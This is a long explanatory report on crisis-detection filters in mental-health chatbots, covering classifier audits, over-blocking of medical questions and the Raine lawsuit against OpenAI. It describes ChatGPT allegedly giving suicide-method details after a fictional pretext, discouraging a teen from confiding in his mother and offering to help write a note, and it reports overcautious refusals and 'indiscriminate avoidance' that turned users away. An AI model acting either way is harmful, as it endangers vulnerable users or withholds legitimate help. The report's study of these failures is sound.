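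Each message in that test contained every relevant fact, and the median length was 564 words, far more than Cerebral's patients usually wrote. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that chatbots may perform differently when they have to draw the facts out through conversation. The chatbots' wrong ratings were too urgent 97% of the time. If a service sent an ambulance every time this happened, its users would have new reasons to keep quiet.

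### Three reasons a filter misses someone

A keyword filter can miss a person in crisis who uses words that aren't on its list, only hints at the crisis, or doesn't mention it. The table gives an invented example with 100 people in crisis.

| What the person wrote | People | Found by word list | Found by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed word | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A plain statement in unlisted words | 5 | 0 | 4 |
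| Only hints | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Nothing about the crisis | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 40 |

The classifier's recall is 89% among the 45 people who wrote something, much higher than the list's 67%. Among everyone in crisis, the classifier's recall is only 40%, compared with 30% for the list.

Unlisted words are the easiest problem to fix, because either a new list entry or a good classifier can catch them. Catching hints requires a classifier that uses the surrounding conversation. That classifier also has to receive the messages, which Cerebral's word list would have prevented. *Two-Stage Voting* describes a safer arrangement for social media posts, in which a small classifier settles about two-thirds of cases and passes the ambiguous ones to larger models. Some hints will still be too faint for any reader to notice, and lowering the threshold to catch them will flag many people who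 are merely sad.

No classifier can get people to disclose distress they are keeping to themselves. An operator can ask users directly how they are, explain exactly what will happen if they answer honestly, and avoid responses that frighten them, but these steps are separate from the filter.

An operator could check whether its filter misses signs of distress or whether users leave them out. It would collect what people wrote before crises that came to light in some other way, such as a call from a relative, and mix in messages from similar users who had no crisis. Clinicians would read them without knowing which were which, because knowing the outcome could lead them to see signs that aren't there. If the clinicians spot a crisis that the filter missed, the filter needs work. If they can't tell the two groups apart, the operator would do better to spend its money on giving users a reason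 to say that they are in distress.

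## Learned safety filters in mental-health chatbots

People who open a mental-health chatbot usually want to talk about how they feel, so their messages often contain text relevant to its safety filter. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports that early popular chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa used prepared scripts and decision trees. A list of trigger phrases suits that design because it gives the program a simple rule for leaving the script and showing a helpline. Newer chatbots generate their replies with a language model, and their makers increasingly use learned classifiers to look for crises.

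Tests of wellness and companion apps have found many failures. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these tests. De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that companion apps often failed to recognise a crisis or respond appropriately. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) found that mental-health chatbots often didn't give the right emergency number for the user's region until the user asked again.

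In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026) had three psychologists score the crisis support in six current apps. Wysa scored highest, with 40.3 out of 65 points, and the lowest score was 13. None was rated "good". Several apps hid their crisis resources behind the chat or sent users to websites with broken links. The scores mostly reflect how easily a user can find and use help. The psychologists typed unambiguous crisis messages, so the test shows little about how the apps respond to hints of a crisis, and it didn't measure false alarms.

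### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company.

Ash has two safeguards. The language model that talks to the user is trained to recognise risk and to give a crisis number in its reply. The other safeguard is a classifier that is applied only to the user's messages, not the model's replies. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks those flags. If this model confirms a risk, a banner with crisis resources appears and the conversation continues under closer monitoring for up to five turns. Cerebral's system also had a broad first stage and a more precise second one, but Ash's first stage is a learned model and isn't limited to listed words.

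The researchers took 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Another language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read the conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
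| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chat model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if it was flagged in at least one of four readings. The clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms, so in December the researchers required three flags.

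All three conversations without crisis resources involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation just before leaving. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning a helpline, and the user then wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The researchers count this last conversation as a failure, which is consistent, but their measure records whether a phone number appeared, not whether the user got help.

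Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% (3 out of 800). This slightly flatters the system, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk. Of the 80 real cases that the classifier missed, the chat model also missed 3, or 3.75%.

One of the classifier's misses involved a user who had made up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and different levels of danger, and had explained it to Ash. Later, the user wrote only in the code. The classifier didn't flag the messages, but the chat model recognised the symbols and offered crisis resources. No keyword list could have contained this code, and the user wasn't trying to evade anything.

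### The rule of three

These results depend on the judge, because clinicians never saw any conversations it had missed. The researchers therefore drew another 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and had clinicians label them without seeing the output of the judge or the classifier. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

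Finding no failures in 600 conversations doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose that a share *p* of all conversations contain a crisis that Ash misses. The chance of drawing 600 conversations without finding one is

(1 − *p*)^600.

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.5%. If the true rate were any higher, the sample would probably have contained at least one failure. By the general rule of three, if something never happens in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/600, or 0.5%.

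The 0.5% is a share of all conversations, including the 594 without a crisis, not a share of crises. In 20,000 conversations, 0.5% would be 100 missed crises. If 1% of those conversations involved a crisis, as in the sample, there would be about 200 crises, and Ash could miss half of them and still be within the limit.

| Question | Misses found | Cases examined | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of all conversations contain a missed crisis? | 0 | 600 conversations | 0.5% |
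| What share of crises does Ash miss? | 0 | 6 crises | 46% |

The second limit comes from an exact calculation, because the rule of three is too rough for six cases. To show with similar confidence that Ash misses fewer than 5% of crises, clinicians would need to find about 60 crises and confirm that Ash missed none of them. At this prevalence, they would have to read about 6,000 random conversations.

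Ash's true miss rate is probably far below 46%, since the main audit found only three failures in 20,000 conversations. But that audit is convincing only if the judge detects nearly every crisis, and the evidence for the judge's recall comes from the same six cases. The judge and the chat model are both language models, so they may miss the same faint hints.

The researchers don't report how the classifier would do alone, but the sample allows a rough estimate. If about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk and the classifier missed at least 80, its recall was no higher than about 60%. Six cases are very few, though, so the true number of risky conversations could be over 400, which would allow a recall of about 80%. Either way, the low failure rate is due in large part to the chat model. A company that added the same classifier to a chatbot without this training shouldn't expect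 the same result.

Some of Ash's safety may come from avoiding the subject. In a separate test of the chat model alone, Stamatis and colleagues asked 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians in an earlier study had rated four of these questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, as very low risk. GPT-5 always answered those four directly, while Ash did so 5% of the time. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and GPT-5 93%. An indirect answer may be reasonable if it is meant to find out why the user is asking. But the researchers accept that the pattern could be "indiscriminate avoidance", and a student or a worried friend would find it unhelpful.

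### Verily's filter and its rivals

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares Verily's crisis filter with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The first test used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. Verily's filter missed only nine crises and raised seven false alarms, but Verily had created the messages itself. The researchers repeated the comparison on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA dataset, after two clinicians had checked the labels.

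| Filter | Verily's data: recall | Verily's data: false-positive rate | NVIDIA's data: recall | NVIDIA's data: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 42% | 0.1% | 88% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 76% | 24% | 91% | 11% |

Verily's filter had the highest recall on both datasets, but its large overall lead on the first one nearly disappeared on the second. The differences in false-positive rate on the second dataset were not statistically significant.

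Verily's own messages were probably too easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger directly, and the harmless ones concerned things like appointments, insurance and lab results. The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly. The set didn't include the jokes and exaggeration that had overwhelmed Facebook's reviewers. A decent keyword list might also have done well on it, but the researchers didn't test one.

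A filter's expected precision depends heavily on the test set. Nelson and colleagues project that, at roughly Cerebral's rate of crises, Verily's filter would have a precision of about 40% with its error rates on the first dataset but 3.4% with its error rates on the second. The lower figure means about 28 false alarms for every real crisis, more than the 20 that Cerebral's staff were willing to read. OpenAI's and NVIDIA's filters would also exceed that limit with their error rates on the second dataset.

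Companies often test filters on their own data, which isn't necessarily dishonest. A developer that has thought hard about what counts as a crisis will use the same definition for the filter and the test, so rival filters lose points for following a different one. NVIDIA's filter, in turn, may have had an advantage on the second dataset, because NVIDIA had trained it on some of those messages.

OpenAI's filter has categories for violence, self-harm and suicide, but none for psychosis or neglect. The table shows each filter's recall by type of crisis on Verily's data.

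| Type of crisis | Verily | OpenAI | NVIDIA | Did OpenAI design its filter for this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards others | 99% | 92% | 100% | Yes |
| Self-harm | 94% | 70% | 84% | Yes |
| Suicide | 94% | 68% | 76% | Yes |
| Eating disorders | 88% | 27% | 58% | Partly |
| Psychosis | 96% | 21% | 69% | No |
| Neglect | 95% | 10% | 51% | No |

OpenAI's filter missed 90% of the messages about neglect. Blaming it for this would be unfair because it wasn't meant to cover neglect, but a company that relied on it to protect children would still need to know. A fairer criticism is that it missed about a third of the messages about suicide, which were mostly explicit and in a category it was meant to cover.

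The table is also slightly unfair to Verily, because its filter had to name the right type of crisis while the other two only had to flag the message. Of the 15 eating-disorder messages counted as misses, Verily's filter flagged ten as crises but didn't give them the eating-disorder label. It missed the other five completely, so its recall for eating disorders would be about 96% by the standard used for the other filters. Those five are still more than half of the nine crises it failed to flag.

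Other filters also do worse on less obvious messages. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an openly available classifier with almost perfect precision and recall on 1,200 artificial examples. Its recall was about 89% on a smaller set of indirect and coded examples written by people.

Conversations that resemble therapy are harder still. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, argue that general-purpose filters often can't tell a real crisis from a normal therapeutic disclosure, such as someone describing a suicide attempt from years ago. Clinicians find the distinction difficult too. Sword Health, where the MindGuard researchers work, had clinical experts label the user's messages in its test conversations, and the experts were unanimous on 94.4% of the messages. But 96.3% of the messages were safe, so the experts would have agreed most of the time even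 if they disagreed about many of the dangerous ones. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier that scored 99% against these labels would partly be reproducing one panel's opinions.

### Harmless medical questions

Doctors and patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses, poisons and sedatives. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose filters on 1,100 harmful medical questions, many phrased as professional enquiries, and 1,000 harmless questions from medical exams.

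| Filter | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (IBM) | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) |
| OpenAI moderation | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The percentages for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma come from the counts, which don't match the slightly higher recall figures published beside them.

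As on Verily's data, OpenAI's filter missed more than half of the harmful messages and raised almost no false alarms. The other three caught nearly all of them but would also block some of a medical student's legitimate questions. Llama Guard, for example, blocked a question about safety monitoring and how to relieve severe breathlessness in dying patients. Exam questions are carefully worded and full of clinical detail. A frightened patient who asks whether two extra tablets are dangerous gives much less context, so the false-positive rate for patients could well be higher.

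Blocking a question can also prevent a good answer. Without a filter, one small Llama model gave unsafe replies to only 1.6% of the harmful questions, because it usually refused and suggested something safer. Adding Llama Guard reduced this to 0.1%, but the model's score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 because most users now got a standard refusal. Someone who asked about a lethal dose might therefore miss a reply asking what was wrong.

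### Rules written by clinicians

Explicit rules have returned in a different form. For a system they tested in 2026, Lyu and colleagues asked two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to settle four checks on a chatbot's replies:

1. If the user is in crisis or discussing self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis number.
2. If the user's distress or impairment is at least moderate, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
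3. The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medication it names.
4. If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target.

The system breaks each exchange into 16 facts, such as whether the user mentioned lethal means or whether the reply named a medication. A language model determines 15 of them. The sixteenth, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, comes from an exact text match. Fixed rules then turn the facts into a decision. The first check, for example, fails when

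(the user is in crisis or the context is self-harm) and the reply contains no recognised number.

This system applies its rules to a model's interpretation of the conversation, whereas a keyword filter applies them directly to the user's words. A developer can still trace every decision to a particular rule and fact. The researchers used a program to check all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that the rules always produce exactly one outcome. No program can check a classifier's decisions on every possible message.

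The researchers compared the system with a language model that received the same rules as text and judged each exchange directly. Among 294 replies, 65 already contained 988 or 911, but the model still marked 55 of those as needing a crisis number. When they asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54. The text match never makes this mistake. A keyword rule is ideal for finding a known string in a reply, because nobody is trying to hide the number.

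The rules did worse than the model at recognising a crisis. Of 81 replies that satisfied the first check according to the clinicians' labels, the rules wrongly flagged 39 (48.1%) and the model 23 (28.4%). Each missed two of 13 real violations. The rules raised more false alarms partly because the system treats anything uncertain as dangerous, so if the language model can't determine whether someone is in acute distress, the rules treat them as if they are.

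This caution led the system to block more replies after the researchers revised it. The share blocked rose from 6% to 16% on 500 borderline health questions that most of a panel of filters had classified as harmless. Most of the increase came from a reworded question about acute distress, which the language model more often left undecided. Only 11% of the replies passed unchanged, and most of the others got an added line recommending a professional. Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for deployment. Treating undecided facts as absent would have reduced blocking to 4.8%, but they have no evidence on how many real crises this would miss.

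Some of the rules also have the same faults as a word list. Replies pass the first check only if they contain an American number, so one that correctly gave a British user the number for Samaritans would fail. A reply warning someone that their calorie target is dangerously low counts as giving a numeric target. The advantage is that clinicians can read these rules, see the problem and correct it, though they first have to agree on what the rule should be. The two trainees disagreed on 14 of 94 items about whether the crisis-number check was relevant.

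### What a warning does to the user

In early 2024, Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Most said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and advice to see a professional, had disrupted an otherwise comforting experience. Some felt rejected. One 18-year-old said of being turned away while upset that "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

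Some of these alarms were correct. Anna, aged 24, told a chatbot that she was depressed and had already called a crisis line, which hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. A more accurate classifier would still have flagged her, and she would have received the same reply. The response therefore causes part of the harm that people attribute to false alarms, and it also harms users whom the filter flagged correctly.

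A.D., aged 25, couldn't understand why a chatbot had flagged one of his messages. He hadn't been trying to evade the filter, but he began to avoid similar subjects because a flag "almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". Some students in monitored schools have reacted to filters in the same way.

The interviews can't show how common these reactions are. The participants volunteered, most had milder conditions, and many liked chatbots enough to use them several times a week. Someone who saw a warning, called the number and stopped using the chatbot would have been unlikely to take part. Chatbots have also changed a lot since early 2024. Still, the participants described no harm from the chatbots worse than being turned away, which is a good reason to take their complaint seriously.

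The evidence that helplines work comes mainly from people who called one. Knysh and Pohrebniak cite a study by Gould and colleagues of 1,085 suicidal callers to the American lifeline. The callers were less distressed and less hopeless by the end of the call, and the improvement persisted at follow-up. Some of them might have improved without the call, and the study doesn't show how many people call after seeing a number on a screen. The evidence from Google's helpline box was mixed on that point.

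More personal help has somewhat better evidence. Knysh and Pohrebniak also describe a study by Stanley and colleagues of 1,640 emergency patients. Staff helped some patients write a safety plan, which lists their warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and telephoned them afterwards. Over six months, these patients were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than patients who received the usual care. The study didn't assign patients at random, and a chatbot that helps someone write a plan may not work as well as a nurse who calls back. Still, the result is a reason for chatbots to do more than display a phone number.

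For now, a banner beside a continuing conversation seems the safest response to an uncertain flag. It gives a crisis line number to someone who may need it, and a person flagged by mistake can ignore it and keep talking. Ash and Claude already use banners. Companies could test different versions without withholding the number from anyone, for instance by randomly varying the wording or whether the chatbot first asks what is wrong. They could compare how many people call and how many are still willing to write openly a week later.

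## Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested many times that he get help, but continued talking with him. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems detected the danger and did nothing effective about it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Most public information about the conversations comes from the two sides, and much of it is in dispute.

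According to the *First Amended Complaint* that his parents' law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he told the chatbot that the thought of suicide calmed him. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

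### What the classifier flagged

The family alleges that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's moderation system, a learned classifier, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%.

| Score | Messages | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or lower | 196 | 52% |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% |

A threshold of 90% would have discarded 94% of these flags and left 23 for a single user. A filter can miss most of a person's messages and still identify the person. If the 213 mentions were in separate messages and a filter had only a random 2% chance of catching each one, it would have had about a 99% chance of catching at least one. Real errors cluster, which would lower that chance, but recall per message matters much less when somebody writes about suicide this often.

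A simple keyword list would also have flagged his messages. He used the ordinary word, and on at least one night he wrote that he intended to end his life before morning. Most of these messages fit the first two premises of the argument for word lists, since he wasn't trying to evade detection and he used words that any such list would contain. ChatGPT also identified the danger in March, when he asked whether it considered him suicidal and it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation.

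The family's lawyers may have produced these figures themselves by running Adam's messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), published the day the lawyers filed the original complaint, reported that the figures were already in it, and a defendant doesn't normally have to hand over internal records that early. The lawyers describe the scores as records made in real time. If they produced the scores afterwards, the numbers show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems registered while he was alive. It is also unclear whether the 377 messages include ChatGPT's replies, which mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

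According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A steady rise from 2.5 to 20 a week over those 19 weeks would give only about 210 flags, so some weeks must have had far more than 20 if the total is right.

The family also says OpenAI's documentation claims up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter for rare events. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

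If the complaint is correct, the classifier clearly missed one warning, a photograph Raine uploaded on the last night that showed preparations for his death. It scored the photograph 0% for self-harm. A word list can't read photographs. But anyone who had seen his earlier messages would have understood the picture, so the mistake would have mattered less if an earlier flag had brought a person into the conversation.

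### What happened after a flag

In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers read conversations about harming other people and could ban the user or contact the police. It described no such review for self-harm, and said it was not referring those cases to the police because of users' privacy. If OpenAI's classifier did flag Raine's messages at the time, apparently no one was assigned to read them. At Cerebral, by contrast, a specialist typically assessed a patient's message within 15 minutes.

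OpenAI's main answer is that ChatGPT directed Raine to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). If each of these replies answered a different flagged message, they would cover about 27% of the 377 flagged messages. This is compatible with the family's account that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, as summarised in Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025).

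The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether the response was adequate. The Ash audit looked only for crisis resources, and by that standard ChatGPT succeeded with Raine more than 100 times. But his family alleges that during the same months ChatGPT also gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note.

Raine's parents argue that OpenAI should have ended such conversations. They point out that ChatGPT can refuse requests, as it does for copyrighted song lyrics. But refusing to give dangerous information is different from refusing to talk. Some of the people whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed felt rejected when a chatbot turned them away, and Raine had told ChatGPT that it alone knew about his suicide attempts. Ending the conversation might have pushed him towards his family or left him with nobody.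 It would probably have been safer to withhold the information, keep talking, and alert someone who could reach him.

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, the company instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide, and also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, though the ban on encouraging it remained elsewhere, according to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025). The family's lawyers, who had accused the company of reckless indifference, now accuse it of intentional misconduct.

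To support this, they claim that Raine's messages about self-harm increased tenfold after the February change. Ostrovsky says that the share of Raine's conversations about self-harm increased tenfold, which would be much stronger evidence. Raine's total use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, so the number of messages about self-harm could have increased tenfold while their share barely changed. Neither version shows that the new instructions caused the increase, because Raine may have been getting worse for other reasons.

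### Whether he was an evader

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Raine had got around ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. PolitiFact notes that the terms also prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Futurism quotes a passage in which OpenAI blames the harm partly on Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

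The family's complaint describes one occasion when he did disguise his purpose. On 21 March 2025 he asked ChatGPT about methods. It answered, and offered to help if the question was for a piece of writing, or to be there for him if it was personal. When he asked for more detail, ChatGPT at first did not answer and gave crisis resources. He then said the question was for a fictional character, and ChatGPT answered it.

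Raine had just seen ChatGPT resist, and unless he really was writing fiction, he gave a false reason to get an answer. In sending that message, he fit the definition of an evader, even though ChatGPT had suggested the idea. The suggestion does matter a great deal to who is responsible, because OpenAI can hardly call a use unforeseeable if its own product suggested it to him.

Most of his other quoted messages don't fit. Early the next morning he told ChatGPT plainly that he had attempted suicide. Together, the two sides' accounts put him in every group of users a filter has to deal with.

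| What Raine reportedly did | His attitude to being noticed |
|---|---|
| Told ChatGPT directly that he wanted to die | Open with the chatbot |
| Gave a fictional reason after it resisted | Evading |
| Told ChatGPT that nobody else knew of his attempts | Hiding from other people |
| Tried to let his mother see signs of an attempt | Wanting to be noticed |

He also told ChatGPT that he wanted someone to find signs of his plans and stop him, and the family alleges that ChatGPT urged him to keep those signs out of sight. According to OpenAI's filing, he said that people he trusted had ignored his repeated cries for help. A person can ask for help without mentioning a suicide attempt, so this is compatible with his having told nobody about his attempts.

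One person can therefore be both vulnerable and evading in a single conversation. OpenAI's own defence adds evidence that Raine was vulnerable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued he had shown risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. This history may help OpenAI dispute what caused his death. But the company knows about it because he told the chatbot, so the warning was in the conversation that its safeguards were supposed to protect.

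"Evader" describes a message better than it describes a person, and an operator that has identified an earlier message as a crisis shouldn't forget it when the user offers an innocent explanation. If such an explanation cuts the odds of danger tenfold, a user's 1% chance of being at risk falls to 0.1%, and the operator can reasonably accept the explanation. But for a user who has already described suicidal plans and has a 90% chance of being at risk, the chance falls only to 47%, which is still almost ten times the level at which Cerebral's staff thought a message worth reading.

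A fictional reason like Raine's, unlike a respelling, changes what a language model takes a request to mean, but a word list doesn't take reasons into account. Raine's explanation contained no alarming words, so a list applied only to that message would have missed it. ChatGPT's reply contained explicit words, so a list applied to replies would have flagged it, but it would also have flagged many harmless discussions of novels.

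The full transcripts would show how often Raine disguised his purpose. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. If Raine gave a single false explanation among hundreds of plain statements, "evader" would be a poor description of him. Dozens of false explanations would support more of OpenAI's account, but he would be no less vulnerable.

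### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The complaint says that Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day.

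The family found possible evidence of the problem in OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when tests had several turns. Some of that drop may be due to harder questions rather than longer conversations. Still, the perfect score on single questions was a very poor guide to what would happen over seven months, much as a fixed test set overstates how well a filter resists persistent attackers.

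By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations that it had chosen as likely to cause failures. On a separate test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released that August. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The company doesn't present these figures as error rates for ordinary use, where most conversations are easier.

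### Alerts and human review

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.35 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though it cautions that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve. As a rough calculation, human review at two minutes per person would take 45,000 hours a week, or about 1,100 full-time staff. If half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, the number would double. If reviewers also needed ten minutes per person to read long conversations, the total would be over 11,000. That would be expensive but not impossible for a company of OpenAI's size. Because false alarms add so much work, precision matters even when missing a crisis is the greater fear.

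OpenAI has since moved in this direction. About a week after the lawsuit, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and that parental controls would follow. Since September 2025, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive an alert about signs of acute distress. Such an alert might have told Raine's parents what they didn't know, if he had accepted the link and kept writing as openly.

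Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, usually with the aim of doing so in under an hour.
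4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in, with no details of the chat.

This resembles Cerebral's arrangement of a classifier followed by a person, except that the user has agreed to it beforehand. Munmun De Choudhury, who studied Instagram's hashtag ban and now sits on OpenAI's expert council, welcomed it. Consent should make people less afraid of an alert. Requiring consent also limits who benefits, because someone determined to hide their distress is unlikely to name a contact, and anyone can remove theirs. Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT what she kept from her parents and therapist, might never have switched the feature on.

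That month, OpenAI also began keeping short safety notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported that the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy in its tests. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a novelist as someone at risk for as long as the note lasts, although the company found no loss of quality in ordinary conversations.

Reviewing more conversations reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside companies' staff read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Worry about who reads their chats could make users in distress hold back, as some monitored students did, though the suit isn't specifically about suicide.

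### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to cover Raine's conversations. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT plausibly fits this definition, although OpenAI could argue that it is mainly a general assistant.

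The law bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. At nearly four hours of use a day, Raine would have seen about one reminder a day. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

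SB 243 lets operators choose how to detect suicidal thoughts, whether with a word list, a classifier or the chat model itself, and has no equivalent of the 10,000-entry keyword library in China's standard. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and may struggle to claim that an untested word list qualifies.

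The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It rises when a filter finds more people in crisis, but also when the filter raises more false alarms or sends one user the same message repeatedly. Raine alone could have added more than 100 to the count. It would be far more informative to report how many users got a referral and how many crises the filter missed in a random sample.

### The coordinated lawsuits

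In early 2026, a California court brought several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health together in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The Raines had opposed the move. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

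As of 1 December 2026, the proceeding under Judge Ethan Schulman included 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Other lawsuits are going ahead elsewhere. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight state attorneys general sued separately in October. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

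One of the newer San Francisco cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental alerts and updated its models. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT in plain words whether he should kill himself, a question almost any crisis keyword list would match, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father also told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing", which no such list would include, appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

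A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the families could argue that the way it responds to suicidal users is a design defect, without having to prove that OpenAI was careless.
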